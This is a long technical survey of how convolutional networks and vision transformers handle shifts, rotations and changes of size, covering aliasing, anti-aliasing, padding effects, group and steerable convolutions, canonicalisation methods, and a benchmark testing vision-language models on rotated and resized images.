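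Under the Shannon-Nyquist sampling theorem, the condition for shiftability is at least two kept samples per cycle of the finest wave in the signal. At a stride of 2, the finest wave that meets this condition repeats every four pixels. A row that alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 repeats every two, so keeping every second value turns it into all ones or all zeros, depending on where the row starts. This distortion, which occurs when sampling is too coarse for the finest detail, is called aliasing.

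Shiftability is sufficient for a constant sum but not necessary. For example, interpolating between the broad detector's two kept values of ½ does not recover the peak of 1 between them, but the sum stays constant. Azulay and Weiss add that shiftability also keeps the sums constant when parts of an image move by different amounts, as when an animal changes its posture, provided that each part and the detector's receptive field lie within a region that moves as one.

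### One-pixel changes in six networks

Azulay and Weiss then measured how often a one-pixel change altered a CNN's top label. They used six networks trained to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 categories. Three came from the software library Keras and three from another library, PyTorch. They showed each network 1,000 test photographs and compared its top label before and after the change.

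The experiments changed each photograph slightly in four ways. The crop protocol cut a random square out of the photograph, resized it for the network and then moved the square by one pixel diagonally. The black-background protocol shrank the photograph so that its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black 224-by-224-pixel image and moved it by one pixel. A third protocol replaced the black with colours estimated from the photograph, and a fourth enlarged the small picture by one pixel instead of moving it.

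The top label changed in up to about 30 percent of cases, but the rate varied greatly with the protocol and the library:

| Network | Crop, PyTorch | Crop, Keras | Black background, PyTorch | Black background, Keras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 6% | 5% | 18% | 11% |
| ResNet-50 | 6% | 14% | 20% | 29% |
| DenseNet-121 | 7% | – | 19% | – |

The rate for ResNet-50 alone ranges from 6 to 29 percent. The highest rates come from small pictures on a plain background, a format the networks had not trained on. When the embedded picture was about 220 pixels wide, close to the size the networks expected, the rate fell to about 10 percent. The often-repeated figure of 30 percent is therefore at the upper end of the range and is not typical of ordinary photographs. The test was still mild in one respect, because the researchers applied a fixed change and did not search for the shift most likely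 to cause an error.

Azulay and Weiss found that training on randomly placed crops taught networks to ignore small shifts mainly in images like those in the training set. ImageNet has what they call photographer's bias, because people tend to put their subject in the middle and fill the frame with it. When the researchers marked the eyes in pictures of Tibetan terriers, they found that almost all the pictures were centred close-ups of the dog's face. A network can fit such pictures perfectly even if it tolerates only a narrow range of positions and sizes.

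To test this explanation, they scored each test photograph by its similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the training set, using the features in ResNet-50's second-last layer. One-pixel shifts hardly ever changed the label of the most typical photographs but changed that of the least typical nearly 30 percent of the time, even though every photograph went through the crop protocol. The invariance the networks had learned from shifted crops was thus largely example-based.

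Networks are also less certain about unusual photographs, and when two labels are almost tied, a tiny change can easily switch which one ranks first. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the probability that the networks gave to their original top label also changed more, on average, for unusual photographs. Over all photographs, the average change was about 4 percentage points in the PyTorch networks under the crop protocol, and 6 to 9 on a black background.

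### Blurring before subsampling

Engineers normally prevent aliasing by blurring a signal before they sample it. Early CNNs did something similar by averaging neighbouring responses, but designers later preferred the maximum because it gave better accuracy. Zhang showed that a network can combine max-pooling with blurring. Max-pooling with a stride of 2 takes the maximum of each pair of neighbours at every position and then drops every second result. Only the second step causes aliasing, so Zhang inserted a blur before it.

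Ordinary max-pooling turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, with its ends joined, into 0, 1, 0, 1. After the row is shifted by one pixel, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1, so the sum doubles from 2 to 4. With a blur that weights three neighbouring values in the proportions 1, 2, 1, the result is 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 after it. Both add up to 3, although the separate values still differ.

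Zhang measured consistency on ImageNet, or how often a network gives the same label to two randomly shifted versions of an image. A five-pixel blur raised ResNet-50's consistency from 89.2 to 91.3 percent and AlexNet's from 78.2 to 82.5 percent. ResNet-50's accuracy also rose, from 76.2 to 77.0 percent, which surprised Zhang because blurring removes information. In a VGG network for small images, the widest blur added only about 12 percent to the running time. *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (2020) proposes a refinement where the network computes a different blur for each place in the image.

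Blurring only partly solves the problem because nonlinear steps follow it. In an example from Azulay and Weiss, a single 1 in a row of zeros is blurred with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and then sampled at every second position. The kept values are 0, 4, 4, 0 for one position of the 1 and 1, 6, 1, 0 for the next. Both add up to 8, but if the next step removes everything below 5, only the 6 in the second row remains. Stronger blurring does not fix this, since even an ideal filter leaves small differences that a threshold can enlarge. In Azulay and Weiss's black-background protocol, networks with Zhang's blur still changed their answer about 15 percent of the time.

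### Choosing the grid to suit the image

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, start from the fact that a layer with a stride of 2 can sample its input on four possible grids, keeping either the even or the odd rows and either the even or the odd columns. An ordinary CNN always uses the same grid. When the image moves by one pixel, the values on one grid move to another, so the same four sets of values exist before and after the shift.

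Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, keeps whichever grid has the largest sum of squared values, which is in effect a small canonicalisation at each subsampling layer. For the sharp detector in the earlier table, the grid it keeps is always the one that contains the 1. Both versions of the image then yield the same numbers, apart from a shift, so a later threshold has the same effect on both.

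A ResNet-18 with adaptive sampling was 100 percent consistent and 94.0 percent accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.9 and 92.0 percent for the ordinary version. It was perfectly consistent even before training. Chaman and Dokmanić also tested the networks on upside-down photographs. Consistency fell from 97.8 to 84.9 percent for a network trained on shifted images and from 98.2 to 89.2 percent for one with a five-pixel blur, but it stayed at 100 percent with adaptive sampling. All these networks, including the perfectly consistent one, were less than 48 percent accurate on the upside-down photographs.

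The guarantee covers only cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other, and it requires filters that also wrap around the edges. When a real camera turns slightly, one column of the scene leaves the picture and a new one enters. The new pixels can affect the responses beside them and, layer by layer, the rest of the feature map. With shifts of this kind and ordinary borders, adaptive sampling raised the consistency of ResNet-18 from 90.8 to 95.1 percent, and to 96.3 percent when combined with a blur.

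### Position information from the border

A filter that is three positions wide needs a value from beyond the edge when its centre is on the first or last pixel. Most CNNs supply a zero, which is called zero padding. This lets the network use the border as a reference point for position. For example, if a filter copies into each position the value of its right-hand neighbour, on a row with positions 1 to 8, a lit pixel at position 8 produces a 1 at position 7. A lit pixel at position 1 would have to produce its 1 at position 0, which doesn't exist. The largest value on the map is therefore 1 for the right end and 0 for the left end, so the output depends on the pixel's position even after global pooling.

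Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, trained a network with a single 5-by-5 filter and global max-pooling to tell whether a picture was in the top left or the bottom right corner of an image, and it did so perfectly. In deeper networks, this sensitivity to position extends farther from the border, because receptive fields grow until they include it. ResNet-18 could still distinguish the two positions when the picture was 128 pixels from the edge, and every point in a standard 224-by-224-pixel image is within 112 pixels of an edge.

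A second experiment showed how this can cause errors. The task was to classify images by whether a red block was left or right of a green one. In the training images, pairs with red on the left were near the top and pairs with green on the left were near the bottom. A network with zero padding scored 99.8 percent on new images with the same arrangement but 8.4 percent when the researchers swapped these heights. It had relied on the height of the blocks, which was irrelevant to the task.

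Kayhan and van Gemert propose fixing this by adding enough padding for every weight in the filter to pass over every pixel. A network with this padding scored 89.7 percent on both versions of the test. On ImageNet, the padding raised ResNet-50's consistency from 90.2 to 91.4 percent, and with only 50 training images per category it raised accuracy from 26.4 to 31.1 percent. Training took 15 percent longer.

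Other work supports the idea that padding helps CNNs encode position. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) reports that position is much harder to read out from VGG-16 without zero padding. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) reports that CNNs encode more position information with two rows of zeros than with one. According to *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021), position information can survive even averaging over the whole image because the network encodes it in the pattern of activity across feature maps.

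Position is sometimes useful for recognition, since sofas tend to be at the bottom of photographs and sky at the top. Azulay and Weiss warn that translation invariance for every possible image may lower accuracy on photographs with a strong bias of this kind.

### Patch grids and position codes

A vision transformer subsamples heavily in one step, when it cuts the image into patches, rather than through a series of layers. This step is equivalent to a convolution whose stride is the width of a patch. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, only 1 in 256 whole-pixel shifts lines the patches up with the original grid. After a shift of one pixel to the right, every patch loses a column of pixels on one side and gains one on the other, so the list of pixel values for every patch changes. Even a shift of exactly 16 pixels makes a difference, because of the position codes.

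Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, redesigned each of these steps. Their network reduces the image gradually with a few convolutional layers, instead of cutting it up in one step, and filters out the finest waves before each reduction. It has no position codes. To keep the new detail created by nonlinear steps from causing aliasing, both in these layers and in the later blocks, the network enlarges the maps to a finer grid before each nonlinear step, then filters and reduces them.

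They also had to replace standard attention, which computes a weight for every pair of patches with a nonlinear formula that isn't equivariant to shifts smaller than a patch. Their version instead computes a weight for every pair of features by multiplying the two features' values at each patch and adding up the products over the image. A shift leaves these weights unchanged if the feature maps contain no detail too fine for the grid. The network uses the weights to mix the features at each patch. Because the weights stay the same and the features move with the image, the mixed features move with it too.

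The researchers compared this network with XCiT-Small, the transformer it is based on, and with a version of XCiT-Small that used adaptive sampling. The first four columns of results are percentages for ImageNet photographs, and all the shifts are cyclic. For worst-case accuracy, a photograph counts as correct only if the network labels it correctly at every shift of up to three pixels, in steps of half a pixel.

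| Network | Accuracy | Same label after a whole-pixel shift | Same label after a half-pixel shift | Worst-case accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Small | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 71.3 | 69 hours |
| With adaptive sampling | 81.3 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 78.2 | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 81.1 | 487 hours |

The alias-free network loses almost no accuracy in the worst case, but it took seven times as long to train on the same eight graphics processors. Most of the extra time goes into enlarging and reducing the feature maps. The researchers also moved a crop across a larger photograph by up to six pixels, as a turning camera would. The alias-free network was no longer almost perfectly consistent, as it had been under cyclic shifts, but it was still more accurate in the worst case than the other two networks and three additional transformers.

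### Averaging over patch grids

*Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (Ercan, 2026) describes a way to reduce a trained network's dependence on the position of its patch grid without changing the network. The method is for tasks in which a network must label every pixel or estimate its distance, where the grid matters most near the edges of objects. It runs the network four times, with the grid in its usual place and then shifted by half a patch horizontally, vertically and in both directions. It then maps the four outputs back to the original pixels and averages them. This is Pitts and McCulloch's average over a group of transformations, limited to 4 of the 256 possible grid positions for 16-pixel patches, so some dependence on the grid remains.

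Pixel labelling is scored by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true regions by their combined area, then taking the mean over categories. On ADE20K, a collection of varied scenes, averaging raised this score from 48.8 to 49.6 percent for the transformer DINOv3 and from 43.8 to 45.2 percent for the older DINOv2. It also reduced errors in estimated distance by about 4 percent.

Averaging several outputs often helps regardless of why they differ, so Ercan ran a control on Cityscapes street scenes. One pass scored 52.9 percent, four passes with ordinary image shifts scored 53.2, and four passes with the structured grid positions scored 53.5. About half of the gain therefore came from averaging over shifts in general. The four passes took 4.2 times as long as one, and eight passes gave no further improvement. Averaging the patches' lists of numbers before the transformer processed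 them would have taken less computation, but it made the results much worse.

### How large the defect is in big pretrained models

Some researchers hoped that very large training sets would make these repairs unnecessary. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) tested this by shifting a crop of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel, so that one column or row left the image and another entered. The photographs were chosen so that the object stayed in view. The models tested included OpenCLIP, trained on two billion captioned pictures; DINOv2, trained on a very large unlabelled collection; ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-L, which are CNNs trained on ImageNet; and AFC, a CNN designed to avoid aliasing.

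The table shows how often a one-pixel shift changed the network's output. "Worst" means that at least one of the possible one-pixel shifts changed it. For the last column, the researchers used the network's internal description of the photograph to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same category, and counted how often the choice changed.

| Network | Label, random shift | Label, worst shift | Most similar picture, worst shift |
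|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 37.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 34.4% |
| AFC | 1.0% | 2.7% | 10.2% |

Shifman and Weiss's main figure of about 40 percent refers to the last column. This test is severe because all the candidates show the same kind of object, and a slight change in the description can swap two almost equally similar pictures. For labels, the rate after a random shift is 2 to 6 percent, far below the 30 percent of the earlier experiment. The descriptions still matter because many other systems take them as input. The comparison gives little support to the idea that scale alone solves the problem, because ConvNeXt-L, trained only on ImageNet, was slightly steadier than DINOv2 and clearly steadier than OpenCLIP.

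The repair that Shifman and Weiss propose works with any trained network. A fixed formula scores every possible crop of 140 by 140 pixels within the image of 224 by 224, and the network receives only the crop with the highest score. After a small shift, the same crop usually wins again. The formula doesn't have to find the object, only to make the same choice both times, and even a filter of random numbers works. For an image n pixels wide, a crop k pixels wide and shifts of up to Δ pixels, the chance that no shift alters the choice is at least

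((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²,

if the winning crop is equally likely to be anywhere. For one-pixel shifts this is (83/87)², or 91 percent, but for nine-pixel shifts it falls to 42 percent. With this method, the worst one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's most similar picture in 4.9 percent of cases instead of 37.6, while its accuracy fell from 84.1 to 82.4 percent.

These measurements date from 2024, and stronger models have appeared since. Ercan's results with DINOv3, a newer transformer, indicate that the position of the patch grid still affects the output for individual pixels, but they do not measure how often a one-pixel shift changes the label of a whole image.

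## Size and picture-plane rotation in neural networks

A convolutional network tolerates shifts at least partly because it applies the same filters at every position. Its design includes nothing comparable for rotation or size. Engineers can address this by applying each filter at several orientations and sizes, or by rotating and resizing the image before it enters the network.

### Why ordinary convolution covers neither

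Let f be an image, ψ a filter and L a quarter turn, and let ⋆ stand for sliding a filter over an image and adding up the products at each position. Cohen and Welling show that

(Lf) ⋆ ψ = L(f ⋆ (L⁻¹ψ)).

Filtering the rotated image gives the same map as filtering the original image with the filter rotated the opposite way, except that the map is also rotated. A filter and its rotated copy usually detect different features, so the new map is not just the old one rotated. The corner detector described earlier therefore misses the figure's corner after a quarter turn.

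Cohen and Welling note that if an ordinary CNN learns the same filter in four orientations, the stack of four feature maps is equivariant to quarter turns, although no single map is. They cite evidence from Lenc and Vedaldi that AlexNet learned such representations from photographs without being designed to. But the network has to learn each copy of the filter separately, and nothing guarantees that the copies will match.

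Size causes the same difficulty. A filter three pixels wide may cover the whole corner of a small letter but only part of one stroke when the letter is five times as large.

### Group convolution with four rotations

Group convolution builds the turned copies into the network. The network learns one filter and produces the other three by turning it. For the corner detector, the four copies are:

```
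  0°        90°       180°      270°

 # .       . #        # #       # #
 # #       # #        . #       # .
```

The layer slides every copy over the image and keeps all four maps. If R is a rotation by r quarter turns, the value of map r at position t is

M_r(t) = Σ f(y) ψ(R⁻¹(y − t)),

where y runs over the pixels. In the example, this value is the number of lit pixels under the copy. The table shows the highest value on each map for the L-shaped figure and for the same figure after each quarter turn.

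| Image | Map for 0° | Map for 90° | Map for 180° | Map for 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As drawn earlier | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Turned 90° | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Turned 180° | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Turned 270° | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A quarter turn of the image moves each map's values one column to the right, and the last column's values go to the first. The maps themselves also turn. If Q is the quarter turn, the new maps are

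M′_r(t) = M_{r−1}(Q⁻¹t).

No value appears or disappears, so the layer is exactly equivariant. The largest value over all positions and all four maps is 3 in every row, and it is invariant for the reason Pitts and McCulloch gave.

The next layer receives four maps for each feature instead of one, so its filters need a separate grid of weights for each orientation. To turn such a filter by 90 degrees, the network turns each grid and moves it to the next orientation. The filter can detect combinations such as a 0-degree corner with a 90-degree corner to its right, which form the bottom edge of a box. Its turned copies detect the same combination on the box's other sides.

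A network that pooled over orientation after the first layer would lose the relative orientations of a figure's parts. For example, it would respond in the same way to four corners that face inwards to outline a box and to the same corners each turned on the spot by 180 degrees to face outwards. It is better to keep the orientations until the last layer and pool there. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) describes a network for images of tissue, which have no natural upright. The network pools over orientation at the end, making its output invariant when it classifies an image and equivariant when it marks out regions, so that the marked regions turn with the image.

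A group-convolution layer can produce more maps than an ordinary layer with the same number of weights. An ordinary layer that turns 64 maps into 64 new ones with 3 × 3 filters has 64 × 64 × 9 = 36,864 weights. A group-convolution layer with 32 features at four orientations has 32 × 32 × 4 × 9 = 36,864 weights but produces 128 maps. It does four times as many multiplications at each position as the ordinary layer.

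Cohen and Welling describe another benefit. If an equivariant network gives the same output for two images, it also gives the same output for both after the same turn, for any turn in its group. So when it learns that images are alike at one of the four orientations, this also applies at the other three. In 2016 their networks matched or beat the best results of the time, with an error rate of 2.28 percent on randomly rotated handwritten digits. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the error rate was 6.46 percent without data augmentation and 4.19 percent with it.

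### Angles between the grid steps

Using each filter at four orientations, 90 degrees apart, does not guarantee the same response to a figure tilted by 45 degrees. A common type of edge filter responds to a smooth edge with a strength of cos φ, where φ is the angle between the edge and the filter's preferred direction. With four copies, the strongest response varies with the tilt from 1 down to cos 45°, or 0.71. Eight copies raise the minimum to 0.92 and sixteen raise it to 0.98, but each new orientation adds more feature maps. Rotating a filter by anything other than a multiple of 90 degrees also requires estimating values between pixels, as with images.

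Steerable filters avoid this estimation. *Learning Steerable Filters for Rotation Equivariant CNNs*, from 2017, calls a filter steerable if a weighted sum of a few fixed filters reproduces it at every angle. The edge filter above is a simple case. Let a be the response of its upright copy and b the response of its copy at 90 degrees. Its response at any angle θ is

a cos θ + b sin θ.

An edge tilted by 30 degrees gives a = 0.87 and b = 0.5, so the response at θ = 30° is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, which is full strength, although no filter in the network has that orientation. The largest response over all angles is √(a² + b²), which is the same for every tilt. Two convolutions can therefore replace any number of rotated copies of a filter. The same method works for more detailed filters, but they need more than two fixed filters.

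The nonlinear step between layers can break rotation equivariance. For example, ReLU leaves the pair (0.87, 0.5) unchanged, but a quarter turn makes the pair (−0.5, 0.87), which ReLU changes to (0, 0.87), reducing its length from 1 to 0.87. A network can avoid this by applying the nonlinear step only to the length √(a² + b²) of each pair (a, b), or by first calculating the responses at several evenly spaced angles. The second method makes the network exactly equivariant only for turns between those angles.

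Weiler and Cesa (2019), in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*, worked out the general theory for rotations and reflections of the plane. Each feature in a steerable network has a rule for how it changes when the image turns. For example, a brightness stays the same, while the direction of an edge turns with the image. These rules restrict the filters' weights, and Weiler and Cesa solved the resulting equations for all such rules. Replacing ordinary convolutions with steerable ones considerably improved accuracy on three collections of small photographs. The photographs are mostly upright, so the gain probably comes from small details such as edges and textures, which appear at every angle even in upright pictures.

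The formula for steering a filter is exact, but a network of steerable filters is only approximately equivariant to rotation because it works on a pixel grid. *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* (2025) compared two ways of constructing the filters and found much larger equivariance errors with the one it calls Cartesian than with the one that uses interpolation. The difference in performance was greatest when the networks had not trained on rotated images, though such training improved even the interpolation design.

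### Filters at several sizes

The same construction works for size if the network applies enlarged copies of a filter instead of rotated ones. Enlarging the image then moves a feature's response to the next larger copy. But sizes do not form a cycle, so enough enlargement moves the response past the largest copy. Suppose a detector has copies 3, 6, 12 and 24 pixels wide, and each responds with 1 to a feature of its own width, 0.3 to a feature half or twice that width, and 0 to anything else.

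| Width of the feature (pixels) | 3-pixel copy | 6-pixel copy | 12-pixel copy | 24-pixel copy | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The maximum is constant from 3 to 24 pixels, an eightfold range, but the sum is constant only from 6 to 12 pixels. Nearer the edges of the range, the sum changes because part of the response would come from a copy that the network does not have.

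The damage can spread through a deep network, much as the effect of the image border does. Suppose the first layer has eight sizes and each filter in the later layers combines two neighbouring sizes. The filter at the largest size lacks one input, so its output is incomplete. In the next layer, the output is incomplete at the two largest sizes, and after four such layers only four of the eight sizes are complete. A designer can prevent this by never combining sizes, but then the network cannot detect a small part attached to a large one.

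Extending the range of filter sizes is difficult at both ends. A copy less than about three pixels wide cannot hold the filter's pattern, and the image contains no finer detail. A copy 24 pixels wide needs 64 times as many multiplications at each position as one 3 pixels wide. It takes less computation to blur and shrink the image and apply the small filter to the result, an arrangement known as an image pyramid.

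*Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (Rahman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reviews networks designed to be equivariant to size. Some combine responses across increasingly blurred versions of the image, some use steerable filters, and some calculate with Fourier components to prevent aliasing. All treat a change of size as a change to the whole image, although in a real scene one object can come closer while the background stays the same.

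### Equivariant vision transformers

Rotating an image by 90 degrees moves each patch of a vision transformer to a new place in the grid and rotates the patch's contents. The move alone would not change how attention processes the patches, since it treats them as an unordered set, but position codes make the result depend on where each patch is. The first layer also converts the rotated contents into a different list of numbers that has no simple relation to the old one.

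*Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) redesigns all of these parts for quarter turns and reflections. The first layer is a group convolution, so each patch's list of numbers has a section for each orientation. Turning the image moves the patches and reorders the sections in a known way. To preserve this pattern, the weights connecting two sections depend only on the angle between them. With four sections, this leaves a quarter as many separate weights as an ordinary layer of the same width has. *Quick ViTs* (2025) describes a similar network for the same transformations.

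Attention compares two patches by multiplying their lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. A quarter turn of the image reorders both lists in the same way, which does not change the total, so the attention between the patches stays the same. Patches that quarter turns would move into one another's positions share a position code, so a 14 by 14 grid has 49 codes instead of 196, and the four corner patches have the same one.

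Subsampling by skipping positions also causes errors under rotation. If a layer keeps positions 1 and 3 of a row of four, then after a half turn it keeps the values that were at positions 4 and 2. To avoid this, Fu and colleagues rotate each orientation's map back to a standard pose, subsample it and rotate the result forward again. They prove that the resulting network is exactly equivariant.

The table compares some of their networks with ordinary versions on ImageNet. Swin is a vision transformer that restricts attention to small windows and progressively merges patches. The equivariant Swin covers only rotations, while the other equivariant networks also cover reflections.

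| Network | Weights, ordinary | Accuracy, ordinary | Weights, equivariant | Accuracy, equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, tiny | 6 million | 74.3% | 7 million | 74.6% |
| ViT, small | 22 million | 78.2% | 17 million | 78.7% |
| ViT, base | 87 million | 77.2% | 38 million | 80.3% |
| Swin, tiny | 28 million | 81.0% | 28 million | 82.1% |

The base model's gain of three points is less impressive than it looks because the ordinary base model did worse than the small one, which suggests that it had too many weights for its training. DeiT-B, a transformer of the same size with a better training method but no equivariance, scored 81.8 percent in the same comparison. The other networks gained about one point or less, and adding reflections to Swin reduced its accuracy to 81.1 percent. ImageNet photographs are mostly upright, so these scores measure a side benefit of equivariance, not how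 well the networks recognise turned objects. In *REViT*, Zaheer, Holston and Park (2026) combined equivariance with a convolutional form of attention and reported better image classification than earlier networks of this kind.

Equivariant networks are a more natural fit for aerial photographs, which have no fixed top. *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (Ông and Bökman, 2026) tests small transformers on PatternNet, a collection of 30,400 aerial images in 38 categories. With a tenth of the training images (64 per category), the ordinary transformer did clearly worse than the equivariant ones. With all 640 per category, the networks performed almost equally well, and one equivariant version seemed slightly worse than the ordinary one.

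Ông and Bökman also built transformers with hexagonal patches. A hexagonal grid maps onto itself after a turn of 60 degrees, so every rotation is within 30 degrees of one that maps the grid onto itself, compared with 45 degrees for a square grid. But with a tenth of the data, a hexagonal network equivariant to turns of 120 degrees and reflections did slightly better than one that also covered turns of 60 degrees. They suggest that this is because the final classification mostly uses features that do not change under rotation. In their networks, the share of such features is one divided by the number of transformations in the group, so a larger group leaves fewer of them. Their networks had at most half a million weights, so the results may not apply to large models.

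### Choosing the most typical pose

Canonicalisation corrects the image before recognition and leaves the recogniser unchanged. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called FoCal, which makes several transformed copies of an image, such as eight rotated in steps of 45 degrees. It uses pretrained models to give each copy a score, called an energy, that is low for images resembling the models' training images. The copy with the lowest energy goes to the recogniser.

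The energy has two parts. The first comes from CLIP, which measures how well an image matches each category name in a list. This part is low when one category matches strongly. The second comes from Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images by removing noise. The method adds noise to the copy and uses the model to predict that noise. The prediction tends to be better, and the energy lower, for familiar kinds of images.

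Turning the input by 45 degrees yields the same eight copies in a different order, apart from small errors in the pixels, so the same copy has the lowest energy and the recogniser receives the same image. Singhal and colleagues point out that this guarantees invariance but not a correct answer. The answer is likely to be correct only if at least one copy looks like an ordinary image, the energy identifies it, and the recogniser works best on ordinary images. Like any method that ignores half turns, FoCal cannot tell a 6 from a 9 that has the same shape when turned upside down.

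Singhal and colleagues compared FoCal with PRLC, a canonicaliser that must be trained for each dataset. FoCal needs no such training, but it matched or beat PRLC in every one of PRLC's own rotation tests and was up to 11 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet. Its advantage over data augmentation was much smaller. On rotated CIFAR-10 images, a small CNN scored 72.0 percent with augmentation, 72.1 percent with FoCal and 73.2 percent with both.

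The main drawback is the amount of computation, since FoCal makes five to ten noise predictions for each of eight copies and so runs Stable Diffusion 40 to 80 times per image. Singhal and colleagues suggest applying it only to images that need it. In a preliminary test, comparing an image's energy with its energy after a quarter turn in each direction identified upright images with 95 percent accuracy. Singhal and colleagues compare their method to mental rotation in people, but the motion experiments described earlier suggest that people do not usually rotate an object before they name it.

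### Learning to rescale parts of an image

Rahman and colleagues use canonicalisation for objects that change size independently. Cutting out and resizing an object is not reversible, because an enlarged object covers part of the scene, so they instead stretch the image in a way that hides nothing. Along a row of pixels with positions from 0 to 1, a stretching is any continuous, strictly increasing function that maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1. For example, a function that maps 0.5 to 0.7 and is linear on either side enlarges the left half by a factor of 1.4 and shrinks the right half to 0.6 of its width. Unlike cutting and resizing, these stretchings form a group.

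A small added network estimates the stretching that brings the image to a standard form, refining the estimate until it stops changing. Rahman and colleagues apply this stretching to the feature maps inside the recogniser rather than to the image, because real changes of size only approximately match a stretching.

In one test, networks read three-digit numbers in which each digit had its own size, from 0.4 to 2 times the original. After training on only 6,000 images, six networks with the method were 2 to 6 percentage points more accurate than versions trained with data augmentation. For a more realistic test, the researchers cut the main object out of ImageNet photographs, filled in the background and put the object back at 0.7 to 1.3 times its original size. On these images, the gains over augmentation were only 0.2 to 0.4 points. Choosing among 64 ways of stretching the whole input image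 lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 4.3 points.

The method also reduced sensitivity to size only slightly. A Swin transformer's accuracy fell from 79.6 percent with objects at their original size to 74.7 percent at 0.7 of that size, a drop of 4.9 points. With the added network, it fell from 79.9 to 75.3 percent, a drop of about 4.6 points.

### Asking vision-language models about rotated copies

Most vision-language models contain a vision transformer without built-in equivariance to rotation or size. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, April 2026) introduced SERGE, a test of how well such models handle these changes. For rotation, a model sees two images and answers yes or no to the question "If I rotate the first image, can I get the second image?" The second image is a rotated copy of the first in half the pairs and a rotated copy of a different image in the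 rest. Guessing at random or always answering "no" gives 50 percent accuracy.

The pictures came from PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, and were rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The characters were 52 printed letters, 52 handwritten English letters and the 1,623 handwritten characters of Omniglot, which come from 50 scripts, some of them rare or invented. They were rotated by 10 to 90 degrees. The table gives overall accuracy and, after the slash, the percentage of rotated copies that the model accepted.

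| Images | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 99.5 / 99.0 | 92.7 / 85.3 | 77.7 / 55.3 |
| Sketches of objects | 92.3 / 84.8 | 86.5 / 73.2 | 57.3 / 14.5 |
| Printed letters | 74.3 / 53.4 | 89.3 / 78.6 | 52.7 / 5.3 |
| Handwritten English letters | 67.8 / 39.1 | 68.3 / 37.0 | 62.5 / 26.9 |
| Omniglot characters | 75.6 / 70.2 | 76.9 / 55.1 | 54.2 / 13.6 |

When the researchers also rotated the photographs by 10 to 90 degrees, GPT-5.2 scored 98.9 percent and Gemini 94.7 percent, so the different angles used for pictures and characters do not explain the gap between their scores.

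Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models depend on recognising familiar content. The gap between photographs and characters supports this, but the results for different kinds of character fit it less well. GPT-5.2 and Gemini both did worse on handwritten English letters, which they must have seen often, than on Omniglot.

For size, the second image showed a character at 0.1 to 0.9 of its original size. GPT-5.2 scored 98.8 percent on printed letters and 79.7 percent on Omniglot, and Gemini scored 99.5 and 82.6 percent. The models did better on size than on rotation, but the size question was also easier, because they were told to ignore size and judge whether the two images showed the same character. On Omniglot, GPT-5.2 scored higher on size only because it was better at rejecting different characters. It accepted 66.2 percent of resized copies as the same character, compared with 70.2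 percent of rotated copies.

### Failing to recognise or failing to say yes

The models nearly always classified pairs of different images correctly, so most of their errors came from classifying rotated copies as different. They may not recognise a rotated shape, or they may recognise it but be biased against reporting a rotation.

For pictures of objects, the second explanation fits better. Qiu and colleagues showed the models the same rotated pictures and asked them to name the object from the seven options. Every model scored at least 94.5 percent, even on sketches. Qwen3-VL-8B named every photograph correctly but scored 50.3 percent on the rotation question, because it almost always answered "no". These models recognise rotated objects but lack a reliable way of reporting that one image is a rotated copy of another.

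Changing the prompt also changed some models' answers. When Qwen2.5-VL-32B had to choose between "same character, rotated" and "different characters", it accepted 81 percent of rotated pairs of printed letters, up from 6 percent, and still rejected every different pair. On Omniglot, its acceptance rose from 13 to 89 percent, but its correct rejections fell from 95 to 39 percent, so it had mostly switched from one default answer to the other. With two worked examples, GPT-5.2's acceptance on the Malayalam script rose from 34 to 85 percent, and its correct rejections hardly changed.

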